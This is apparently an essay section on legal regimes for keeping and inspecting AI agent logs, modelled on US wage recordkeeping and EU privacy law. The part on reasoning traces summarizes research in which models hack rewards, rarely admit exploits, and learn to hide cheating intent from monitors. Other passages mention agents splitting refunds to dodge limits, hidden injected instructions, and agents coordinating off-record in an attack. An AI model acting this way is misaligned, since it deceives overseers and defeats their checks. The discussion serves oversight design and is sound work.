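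Companies could also shorten the log. In *SearchAuditor*, tools returned about 49,000 of the average run's 65,000 tokens, mostly from the web, while the agent's reasoning took up about 15,000. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording identifiers for the passages that entered the model's input. This works for a company's own documents if it keeps the old versions, but not for web pages or emails that somebody else can change or delete, which is where an attacker is most likely to hide an instruction. The company therefore has to keep a copy of outside material in the log, and so stores a great deal of text that other people wrote.

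### Other people's data

A pay record can do harm, since it contains the packer's home address and wages. But it is about the employer's own worker, she knows it exists, and its main purpose is to protect her.

The returns agent's log covers people who never worked for the shop. A customer sending back a blood pressure monitor might mention her diagnosis without being asked. If the shop also lets an agent read a manager's inbox, the log may contain a supplier's confidential prices, a password someone once emailed, and messages from people who don't know the agent exists.

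Two principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply to such logs. Data minimization means that personal data must be relevant and "limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. Storage limitation means that a company may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. To check whether a refund was within the limit, the shop needs the price, the delivery date and the refund amount, but not the diagnosis. Part 516 has no similar limits, and the FLSA doesn't prevent an employer from keeping wage records forever.

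Logging fits these principles badly because nobody knows in advance which log entry an investigator will need. A customer's diagnosis is irrelevant to the refund limit, but it might matter a great deal if the agent was refusing refunds to sick customers.

A legal duty to log resolves some of this tension. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, and the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen notes that a company can cite this minimum to justify its retention schedule. But the minimum doesn't apply where other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR also requires a law imposing such a duty to be proportionate to its aim, so making a log compulsory isn't enough to make it lawful in Europe.

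### What the EU Court of Justice has allowed

In *Worten* (2013), a Portuguese case, the EU Court of Justice held that a record of when each employee starts, stops and takes breaks is personal data. But it also held that a country may require employers to keep the record ready for labor inspectors to consult immediately, as long as the inspectors need such access to do their job.

A year later, in *Digital Rights Ireland* (April 8, 2014), the Court struck down a much broader recordkeeping law. The Data Retention Directive of 2006 required phone and internet companies to keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years, so that the authorities could use it against serious crime. It did not cover the content of messages. The Court accepted the aim but found the interference with privacy disproportionate, for several reasons:

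- The Directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime, and made no exception for those bound by professional secrecy.
- It set no objective limits on the authorities' access to the data and did not require a court or independent body to approve access beforehand.
- It did not tie the length of storage to how useful each category of data was.
- It lacked adequate safeguards against abuse, did not ensure that companies destroyed the data at the end of the period, and did not require them to keep it in the EU.

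Several member states kept similar laws, and the Court has been deciding what they may contain ever since. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) it ruled out general retention of traffic and location data, even for fighting serious crime, but allowed retention targeted at particular groups or places. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it allowed general retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious threat to its national security, and let authorities order companies to preserve data the companies already held. In *SpaceNet* (2022) it rejected a German law with retention periods of only four and ten weeks because the law covered nearly everybody.

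The Court was more permissive in a second *La Quadrature du Net* case in 2024, about a French scheme against online copyright infringement. It accepted general retention of internet addresses, even for minor offenses, provided companies stored them so strictly apart from other data that nobody could combine the two to draw precise conclusions about someone's private life.

These cases don't make the AI Act's logging duty unlawful. They concern communications companies that kept data on whole populations for the police, while the Act covers particular high-risk systems and has companies keep logs mainly to monitor how those systems work. A law that required a full log of every session with every AI assistant would be much closer to the Directive, and worse in one respect, because the logs would contain what people wrote. The Court found in *Digital Rights Ireland* that the Directive left the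 essence of the right to privacy intact, partly because the retained data didn't include the content of communications. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that giving authorities general access to that content violates the essence of the right.

A European logging law would be safer if it applied only to agents with particular powers, such as moving money, and required deletion at the end of the retention period. Wage law never needed to be this selective because a record of hours reveals little.

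### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles, and other publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. The logs are mostly conversations with a chatbot, so they contain less than an agent's log would, but the litigation is the best-known test so far of what happens to such records in court.

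In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu, and most businesses that connect their software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and broke its privacy commitments to users. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein denied the objections, suggesting that OpenAI's user agreement allowed retention for legal proceedings.

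The order also had no effect on customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers. The FLSA requires employers to make records as well as preserve them. A logging law with the same requirement would have to ban zero retention for the agents it covers or require the customer to keep the log.

OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The parties did not explain the exception, but European data protection law is the obvious reason. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked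 to web domains that the publishers had identified, wherever the requests came from.

The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business customers. OpenAI (2025) objected that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate. It had offered to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judges rejected this. Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must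 produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that on March 9 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalize OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, continued deleting after the preservation order, and redacted the sample of 20 million logs so heavily that they were "unusable". They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs would have shown systematic copying. World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence* reports that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". Rijo's *OpenAI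 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that on November 2 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

The main lesson for a logging law is that logs end up being used for purposes other than the one the company created them for. None of the users whose chats were in the sample was a party to the case, and a lawsuit was enough to override a promise to delete their data within 30 days. If every shop had to keep complete agent logs, lawyers in divorces and insurance disputes would soon ask for them. Litigants can demand timesheets too, but timesheets contain little private information about third parties. Legislators should therefore decide in the statute whether parties to unrelated lawsuits can obtain the compulsory part of a log.

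### Redaction, encryption and separate storage

Companies can keep a log and still protect it by removing names and other identifying details, encrypting what remains, and storing the sensitive parts separately under tighter control. OpenAI stored the chats it saved separately, and only a small, audited legal and security team could open them. These measures help, but each makes an investigator's work harder.

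Redaction does little harm when the detail has no value as evidence. Software can replace a password with a label for the account as it writes the log entry, and an investigator will hardly ever need the password. Names are more difficult because they can be evidence. Particle's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* summarizes filings that accuse OpenAI of obscuring news outlets' names and reporters' bylines with billions of redactions. A program that removes personal data treats a byline like any other person's name, even though it is one of the best clues for a publisher looking for copied articles.

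Replacing names with codes is usually better, as long as each person keeps the same code throughout. An inspector can then see that customer C-5518 received two refunds for one coffee machine without learning who she is. If the company gives her a new code in every session, the inspector can't tell that both refunds went to the same person. Consistent codes protect privacy less well, however, because someone who knows when a customer contacted the shop may be able to work out which code is hers.

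Encryption protects a log from thieves but not from anyone who has the key. An investigator can't search the log without the key, and if the company loses it, no one can read the log. Encryption also helps with storage limitation, because a company can make old entries unreadable, even in backup copies, by destroying their key on schedule.

The shop could keep amounts, limits, approvals and times in one file and the conversations in another. An inspector would need only the first file for most refunds. To find out whether a hidden instruction had caused a payment, she would also have to request the conversation and match it to the payment. That takes time, which matters if the agent is still running, and it works only if both files use the same action identifier.

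*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes something similar. It notes that a full log may expose sensitive data, while a summary may omit the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. It would therefore give each audience its own view of the same source record, linked by a common action identifier. A customer might see only the action that affected her, the authority behind it, the company responsible and how to get it corrected, while an auditor would see permissions and policy versions. This is a good design for a logging law, but the complete record would still exist, and a court may order the company to produce it.

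### What a reasoning trace proves

A timesheet records matters of fact, so an inspector can check whether it is true. If the packer writes that she left at 5:03, the inspector can compare this with the door records or ask her coworkers. An inspector can check some of an agent's reasoning trace in the same way. The kettle log's trace recorded the refund as under $100 and within 30 days of delivery, and the order database confirms both. The trace also listed these facts as the reason for paying without approval, but no database can confirm that they were the reason.

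Ezell and colleagues consider traces among the most useful records for finding the cause of an incident, but warn that they don't always reflect the reasoning behind the model's actions. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably made the difference, so they checked whether the trace mentioned it. On average, the trace mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

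They also trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards for wrong answers by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in less than 2% of its traces.

Reasoning traces proved more useful in an experiment at OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a program quit before the tests could fail. A second model that checked for cheating caught 95% of cases when it could read the traces, but 60% when it could see only the actions.

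The two results are compatible because a model can follow a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it, but a complicated cheat takes planning, and the model does much of its planning in the trace. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found support for this explanation. All of these experiments used models that are now well over a year old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

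A trace is therefore much better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the returns agent's trace includes a plan to split a $130 refund in two to stay under the limit, that is strong evidence of a problem, especially if two $65 payments follow. A trace with no sign of a problem is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden instruction caused a payment. If such an influence appears in traces 25% of the time when it is real, and never when it isn't, a trace with no mention of it lowers the probability only to about 43%. An innocent explanation in the trace should count for little more than the lack of a mention.

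Two methods can make up for some of this weakness. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a system in which an agent writes an account of its work, separate software records what it does, and another program scores how well the two match. That would expose an agent that claimed to have checked the delivery date but never opened the order database, though not one that gave a false reason for a real action. To test a stated reason, investigators can run the agent many times with and without the suspicious text, as in the hint experiment. If it pays in 60 runs out of 100 with the text and in 2 without it, the text is very probably the cause, whatever the trace contains. Investigators need the agent's complete inputs and access to the same model version to run this test, so a logging law should treat the inputs as more important than the trace.

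A regulator should also avoid punishing companies for what a trace contains. When Baker and colleagues penalized their model for traces that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. Fining companies for incriminating traces would give developers a reason to train their models this way. Wage law creates a similar temptation for employers, who can avoid paying for overtime by telling a packer to clock out at five and keep working, so that the timesheet shows no overtime.

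## Who keeps the records and who may inspect them

An employer who underpays a worker also holds the records that prove it. The government does not routinely receive copies, so an inspector has to ask for them. This arrangement puts little burden on anyone, but it works only if one company has the whole record and someone outside the company has a reason to ask for it. Neither condition is certain to hold for AI agents.

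### The employer's files and the worker's copy

Section 516.7 of the regulations (eCFR) lets employers keep their records at the workplace or at a central records office, as long as they are "safe and accessible". An employer that uses a central office elsewhere has 72 hours from the Division's notice to produce them. Under Section 516.8, the employer must also redo its calculations, transcribe records, and submit reports drawn from them if the Division asks in writing. For example, an investigator who suspects that a warehouse failed to pay overtime can require the employer to calculate what it owed each packer.

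The deadline for handing over an agent's log matters, but the place of storage hardly does, since the log probably sits on a rented server anyway. An agent that is making bad payments can make thousands more in 72 hours, and software that deletes old entries on a schedule may destroy the relevant ones while the company looks for them. A logging law should therefore require the company to stop deleting entries as soon as the notice arrives, and give it a few days to hand over the files.

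Section 516.8 carries over to agent logs better than almost any other section of Part 516. An inspector could ask the shop for a list of every refund over $100 in November, with the approval next to each, and read full sessions only where the approval was missing. The company can run that search far more easily than an outsider could because it knows its own systems.

Employers with unusual working conditions can also ask the Division for permission to keep records differently, under section 516.9. The Division may agree if the change won't hinder enforcement, and may attach conditions. Until it agrees, the employer must follow the ordinary rules. That requirement is worth copying for AI agent logs, since otherwise companies with novel software could apply for an exception and log nothing while they waited.

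Federal law generally does not entitle workers to a copy of these records, and the FLSA doesn't require a pay stub. Section 516.4 only requires employers to display a notice explaining the Act where employees can easily read it. Many states require more. California requires an itemized statement with each payment of wages, which for an hourly worker includes total hours and each rate of pay, and employers there have at most 21 days to comply when employees ask to see or copy their payroll records. New York also requires a statement with every payment, while Florida has traditionally required none.

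One federal law does require more than one party to keep the records. Under the Migrant and Seasonal Agricultural Worker Protection Act, which the Wage and Hour Division also enforces, a labor contractor who supplies a farm with migrant workers must keep wage records, give each worker an itemized statement, and give the farm copies of the records, which the farm must also keep. Congress was dealing with contractors who might be gone by the end of the harvest. The same rule would suit software that one company supplies and another uses.

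### How an inspection works

If the packer who was $36 short calls the Division, a technician takes the complaint and evaluates it. The office may try to settle the matter by phone with the employer, which the Division calls a conciliation. If it opens a full investigation instead, an investigator may arrive at the warehouse without warning. She shows her credentials and normally won't reveal whether anyone complained, which gives the packer some protection.

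The investigator first establishes whether the FLSA applies, partly from the annual sales records that employers must keep. She then copies the time and payroll records and recalculates the pay. She also interviews workers in private, because timesheets that show everyone leaving at exactly five o'clock may be false. Finally, she meets the employer, explains any violations, and asks for the back pay, which may be owed to many more workers than the one who called.

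An employer that pays back wages under the Division's supervision must give each worker a copy of a receipt and file the original with the Division within 10 days. So the government collects some records under the FLSA, but only after it has found a problem.

Most of these steps would work for an agent's log. An inspector could check whether the law covers the agent, copy a sample of sessions, and compare the payments with the limits. The interviews are harder to replace. If the inspector asked the returns agent in January why it paid $130 in November, the model would only generate a new explanation, since it normally has no information about the session beyond what is in the log. The inspector would do better to interview the employee who set the refund limit and the customers who received the money, and to get the payment service's records.

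The Division can visit only a small share of employers each year. GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act* (2020), a review by Congress's audit office, reports roughly 23,000 to 30,000 minimum wage and overtime cases a year in the 2010s. The Act covered more than 9.8 million workplaces. Even at 30,000 cases a year, with no repeat visits, the Division would need more than 300 years to reach them all. The number of investigators fell by 25% between 2010 and 2019, and in recent years the Division has had fewer than 800, or fewer than one for every 12,000 workplaces. It kept up its caseload partly by declining to investigate low-priority complaints.

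Back wages held up better than staffing. The amount due for FLSA minimum wage and overtime violations rose from $129 million in fiscal 2010 to $226 million in fiscal 2019. The Division's total of $259 million for fiscal 2025 suggests that recoveries haven't collapsed since, although that figure may include other laws.

Cases begin with a worker's complaint or at the Division's own initiative. Relying on complaints alone would miss workers who are afraid to complain, so in 2011 the Division listed 20 priority industries, such as food service, with low pay, many violations and workers who are unlikely to come forward. By 2019 those industries accounted for 80% of its FLSA actions, up from 75% in 2014. GAO was less satisfied with how the Division handled complaints. The Division had closed about 20% of them without action, but the share ranged from 4% to 46% among district offices, and nobody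 could tell whether the offices applied the same standard because the database had no field for the reason.

An inspectorate for agents would get fewer useful complaints than wage inspectors do. A packer knows roughly how many hours she worked and what she was paid, but a customer whose refund request fails may not know that an agent decided it or that the shop's policy entitled her to the money. A customer who receives a refund by mistake has no reason to complain. Regulators would therefore have to rely more on the priority-industry approach and choose their targets by the damage an agent could do. Unlike wage inspectors, they could search the records with software instead of visiting the premises. If logs had a common export format, a few hundred people could probably check a much larger share of companies than the Division does.

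### Subpoenas and their limits

If the warehouse manager refuses to show the records, the investigator can't force her way in. She can get a subpoena, a formal demand for documents that the agency issues itself but only a court can enforce. The Supreme Court has made subpoenas easy to use under the FLSA. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to hand over their records and argued that the government first had to show that the Act covered them. The Court disagreed. It required only that Congress had authorized the inquiry, that the documents were relevant to it, and that the demand wasn't too broad or vague. The agency doesn't need probable cause to believe that somebody broke the law.

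In *Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984), the Court applied the same reasoning to a Wage and Hour official who had served a subpoena for payroll records in the lobby of a North Dakota motel. The Court held that he needed no warrant because the subpoena gave him no right to enter private areas and the motel could challenge it in court before facing any penalty.

In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), a fruit wholesaler had produced sales records that wartime price rules required him to keep. He argued that the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination barred the government from using them to prosecute him. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4, holding that the privilege does not cover records that a valid regulation requires a business to keep. *Grosso v. United States* (1968) narrowed this rule to cases where the requirement's purpose is essentially regulatory, the records are of a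 kind that the regulated person customarily keeps, and the records have some public aspect.

Companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege, so *Shapiro* would matter mostly for people who run agents in their own names. A sole trader's refund log closely resembles the wholesaler's sales records. The log of an assistant that manages someone's medical appointments looks more like a diary, so a court might well refuse to treat it as a required record.

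*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) sets the main limit on inspection. A city ordinance required hotels to keep a register of their guests and made it a crime to refuse to show it to any police officer who asked. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule, five to four, because it gave hotel owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. Nobody had challenged the duty to keep the register, so it remained in force. The majority added that an officer who feared tampering could guard the register until a hearing.

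A US logging law modeled on the FLSA would fit comfortably within these cases, but a law that gave a regulator a permanent live connection to every company's agent logs, and fined companies for disconnecting it, probably would not. "Closely regulated" industries are an exception, but in *Patel* the Court said it had only ever recognized four (liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards), so legislators shouldn't rely on AI becoming the fifth. The freeze on deletion would serve the same purpose as the officer guarding the register.

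Logs of personal AI assistants might get further protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of a person's phone location records, even though the phone company holds them. A user could make a similar argument about a record of everything her assistant read and did.

### One refund, four companies

These cases assume the inspector knows whom to serve. Under the FLSA, that is always the employer, but the shop's $130 refund for a coffee machine involves at least four companies.

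The customer writes to the shop through its website. The shop, as deployer, passes the message to the returns agent, which it rents from a provider. The provider's software runs on servers that belong to a cloud host. The agent looks up the order in the shop's database and sends a tool call to a payment service, which returns the money to the customer's card. Each company records part of this for its own purposes, and a typical division might look like this:

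| Company | Probably has | Probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shop (deployer) | Refund limit, order details, manager's approval if there was one | Prompts, reasoning trace and tool calls, unless the provider passes them on |
| Provider | Conversation, reasoning trace, tool calls, software and model version | Approval that a manager gave by phone or email |
| Cloud host | When the servers ran, who logged in, changes to settings | Meaning of what passed through, which it often cannot or may not read |
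| Payment service (tool operator) | Amount, recipient, time, result, credential used | Refund limit, and the reason for the payment |

An inspector would need records from three of these companies to decide whether the refund was authorized. A fifth company may also be involved, since the firm that sells the returns agent often rents the underlying model from a larger AI developer. The payment service's record is short, but neither the shop nor the provider can edit it, so it is a good check on their records. Wage investigators can use an employer's bank records in the same way.

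Part of the record may also end up somewhere nobody planned. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), summarizing an investigation by the evaluation group METR, reports that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the Hugging Face attack. A duty to keep "the agent's log" might not cover such a board, even though much of the coordination happened there.

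A rough division of labor is emerging among companies and standards bodies. The developer of an agent builds the logging, and the deployer configures and protects it for its own use. Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't establish who must respond when an inspector asks for the records.

### Choosing a custodian

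The deployer is the best candidate for main custodian because it decides what the agent may do, profits from the work, and is the company whose name the customer knows. An inspector can also find it easily. It has an obvious motive to get rid of an embarrassing log, but employers have the same motive with timesheets, and they have been required to keep them since 1938. The more practical objection is that a small shop may not know how to store and search thousands of agent sessions. It could hire a company to do this while remaining responsible for the records, as many small employers do with payroll.

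The provider would keep more complete technical records, in one format, for all its customers. A regulator could then discover with a single request that one software version had overpaid at 500 shops. But the provider would also hold confidential business information from all 500, which would attract thieves and, as the dispute over ChatGPT's logs showed, litigants. The provider is also not neutral, because the log is evidence against it if the model ignored a clearly stated limit.

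An independent third party has less reason than the company to hide records. Until 2022, US securities rules required a brokerage that kept its records electronically to appoint an outside firm that had access to them and promised to give them to the SEC if the brokerage did not. Brokerages complained that this was costly and opened their systems to an outsider. The SEC now lets a senior executive make the promise instead, which costs less but relies on an employee of the company under investigation.

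An outsider can also inspect records without storing them. Under the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), licensed independent auditors would examine the developers of the most advanced models. Auditing every shop that uses an AI agent for refunds would be far too expensive, but audits might suit the few providers that supply agents to thousands of shops.

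Logs would be hardest for a company to lose if it had to file them all with the government. Wage law requires this on federally funded construction, where contractors generally submit a certified payroll every week. The government can insist on this because it is paying for the work, and each payroll is only a page or two of names, hours and rates. The closest equivalent for machine activity is the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC ordered after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. US exchanges and brokerages report every order, change, cancellation and trade to a central database, usually by the next morning. The system took about a decade to build and costs well over $100 million a year to run. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring investors' names and addresses because it was dangerous to keep them all in one place. Agent sessions are not short and standardized like stock orders,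 and a government archive of them would hold many private conversations.

The best arrangement is probably the one used for migrant farm labor. The deployer would hold the record and answer to the inspector. The provider would have to give the deployer a complete copy in a usable format, without charging extra or requiring the deployer to renew the contract. The payment service would keep its ordinary records and produce them if asked. The government would store only reports of serious incidents and records it had requested in an investigation.

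### Home computers and contracts to store nothing

Some agents have no provider who can keep a log. A person can download a model, run it on her own computer and give it access to her email and files. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that the EU's logging rules overlook this case because they assume a central provider with a log server. He proposes that people have a right to a complete and verifiable record of whatever an agent did on their own hardware. To provide that record, Zhang built PunkGo, a program that sits between the agent and the computer and records each action it lets through, so the agent can't leave an action out.

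This protects the user from her agent but not other people from the user. As Zhang acknowledges, someone with full control of the computer can stop the program, change the stored data and rebuild the log. The user can still keep the log for her own purposes, but an inspector couldn't rely on it as evidence against her.

Zhang also suggests that the program would help individuals comply with the AI Act on their own. Many of them have no obligations as deployers, because the Act's definition excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional activity. That exclusion seems right. The FLSA regulates employers and doesn't require people to record the hours they spend on their own housework, and a law that made everyone log a private assistant would be intrusive and unenforceable. The bank will have a record of any payment such an agent makes.

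When an employee runs an agent on her own laptop for work, her employer is the deployer but may never see the log. Wage law addresses this problem for people who sew or assemble goods at home. Section 516.31 requires the employer to give each homeworker a handbook, in which she enters her hours as she works. She hands it in at the end of each pay period so that the employer can copy the entries and calculate her pay, and the employer keeps the book once it is full. The equivalent for agents would be software on the laptop that records each session and regularly uploads the work-related ones.

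Zero-retention contracts, such as OpenAI's, leave a similar gap if the deployer's software saves only the agent's answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such contracts, so a ban would be clumsy. A better rule would let a provider store nothing if it first sends the complete record to a deployer that has agreed to keep it.

### "Under their control" in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides the duty to keep logs between providers and deployers according to who controls the logs. Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, with the same wording about control. Both must keep the logs for at least six months.

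Limiting the duty to logs under a company's control avoids ordering a company to keep something it has never had. When both companies have a copy, both must keep it, which is a useful safeguard. But companies can arrange not to have control. The European Commission's 2021 proposal referred to logs under the provider's control through its contract with the user or by law. The final Act dropped that wording, but in practice the contract still largely decides who holds the files. If the contract says the provider will store nothing, the provider may have little or nothing to keep. Under the FLSA, by contrast, an employer can't avoid the duty by arranging for the timesheets to belong to someone else.

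Other parts of the Act narrow the gap. Article 12 still requires the provider to build in logging, and the provider's instructions must, where relevant, describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. The provider must also have a written agreement with companies that supply tools or components for the system, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. A cloud host or payment service that is neither provider nor deployer has no logging duty under these articles.

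Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act, and they are the closest European equivalent of the Wage and Hour Division. Providers must give these authorities access to the logs they control when they receive a reasoned request. The Act also extends the EU's general powers of product inspection to deployers, so the authorities can demand documents from them and visit them unannounced. Financial supervisors generally act as the market surveillance authority for banks, and data protection authorities do so for most police and border uses.

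These authorities will have no logs from high-risk systems to request until December 2027 at the earliest, and the refund agent's log will probably never be one of them. But that log contains customers' personal data, so under the GDPR a data protection authority can already order the shop to hand over what it needs for an investigation. The authority can object if the log contains too much personal data, but not if it has too little detail to show whether the refund was authorized.

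### The American bills

No US agency has a general power to inspect agent logs, but several could obtain existing ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices, and it can order companies to answer questions about how they do business, as it did in 2025 with the makers of companion chatbots. The SEC and FINRA can examine a brokerage's records, and bank examiners can examine a bank's. Outside regulated industries, though, companies usually don't have to keep agent logs, so the FTC could often obtain only those a company had chosen to keep.

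The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on September 9, 2026, would do little to change this. It directs NIST to write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling AI agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these standards should cover "tamper-proof logs" of agents' actions, and that NIST would have a year to write them. But the release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), doesn't mention logs. It lists an inventory of every agent on an organization's systems, proof of who built and operates each one, real-time monitoring, and the ability to cut off an agent's access. Neither account specifies who would keep the records, for how long, or who could inspect them.

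IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) quotes Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, saying that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent". That comparison fits the release better than it fits the Axios report, because police can use a license and a plate to find out who is responsible for a car, but not where it has been. The inventory would still help to expose shadow agents.

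The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, Axios reports, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal work to meet them. The sponsor's release describes a firmer rule, under which federal contractors and agencies would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Either way, the government would be using its position as a customer, as it does when it requires weekly payrolls from construction contractors. The standards could also affect other customers, because providers that sell to the government may find it simpler to give everyone the same software.

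In June 2026, Gottheimer proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that is more specific about access. It would require logs to be portable and accessible to deployers and "authorized relying parties". Portability would help a shop change providers without losing last year's records. In identity systems, a relying party is a service that accepts a credential somebody else issued, so the phrase seems to cover a payment service that accepted the agent's request. It might not cover the customer or a regulator.

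Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on July 21, 2026, covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms. The bill would require these agents to act in the user's best interests and would create an FTC registry of trusted agents, according to Warner's office (2026). *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), his office's summary of the June draft, describes a duty to keep real-time records of what the agent does and make them available to the user. The FTC could remove repeat violators from the registry. Of the American proposals, this one comes closest to giving the record to the person it concerns, and it names an agency with some power to punish. Its weakness is that it treats the user as the only person with an interest in the log.

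### A copy for the customer

An agent can affect people who never used it. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's trip. The airline and the agent's user may both have a complete record, while the passenger has no notice of what happened, no reference number and nobody to ask for a correction. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, such as papers and manuals. They found clear evidence of monitoring records in 37, of a way to recover from a wrong action in two, and of a way for people to challenge an action in only one. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail rather than a representative sample, and companies may have complaint procedures that these documents don't describe.

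The GDPR already lets a person ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which can include log entries. In *Pankki S* (2023), a Finnish bank employee who was also a customer wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his account. The EU Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not to the names of the employees who had made them on the bank's instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights. An agent has no privacy to protect, so a company would find it harder to justify refusing to say which agent opened a customer's file. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a listed high-risk system, with some exceptions, for a decision that seriously affects them.

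These rights help only people who know they should ask. The California pay statement is a better model because workers receive it without asking. After a payment, refusal or cancellation, the company could send everyone directly affected a short receipt stating what the agent did, which company is responsible and how to object, with an identifier for finding the full log entry. Some developers already favor giving users a running list of an agent's actions, which would supply most of the receipt's content, though the passenger would need only one line of the list.

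A law requiring receipts would need exceptions, such as when an agent acts on a confidential tip about fraud and a receipt would alert the suspect. Companies whose agents take millions of small actions would also complain about the volume, with some justification, and people who received a notice for every file an agent read would learn to ignore them all. Limiting receipts to actions that move money, end a service or refuse a request would keep the number manageable. People would then read their receipts and complain about some of them, and a small inspectorate needs those complaints to know where to look.

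## How long the records are kept

When a customer complains in June about a payment that an agent made in November, an inspector needs a log that somebody has kept for seven months. The FLSA lets the Wage and Hour Division decide how long employers must keep their records. The Division requires employers to keep payroll records for three years and the supporting time cards and rate tables for two.

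### Two periods, two kinds of clock

Sections 516.5 and 516.6 of the regulations (eCFR) set the minimum retention periods and, for most records, the date each period starts.

| Record | Minimum period | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records, including daily and weekly hours | 3 years | Last entry |
| Union agreements, pay contracts, certificates | 3 years | Last date in effect |
| Total sales and purchases | 3 years | Not specified |
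| Time cards with start and stop times, piecework tickets | 2 years | Last entry |
| Tables of pay rates | 2 years | Last date in effect |
| Orders, shipping and billing records | 2 years | Last entry |

The last row covers only papers that the business makes or keeps anyway. They can still help an inspector. For example, a delivery slip signed at 7 p.m. casts doubt on time cards that show everyone leaving at 5 p.m.

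The starting dates would matter even more for agents. Suppose the online shop sets its $100 refund limit in 2025 and leaves it unchanged until 2028. If a two-year retention period started when the shop set the limit, the shop could delete the record in 2027, while the agent was still applying the limit. Starting the period on the last date the limit was in effect avoids this. Like a table of pay rates, an agent's standing instructions, permissions and model version each govern thousands of transactions, so the same rule suits them.

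Counting the retention period from the last entry works less well for agent logs. A weekly time card is complete at the end of the week, but an agent might add to a single log for years, and the retention period would not start until the entries stopped. A logging law should count from the end of each session, or from the end of each day if a session has no natural end.

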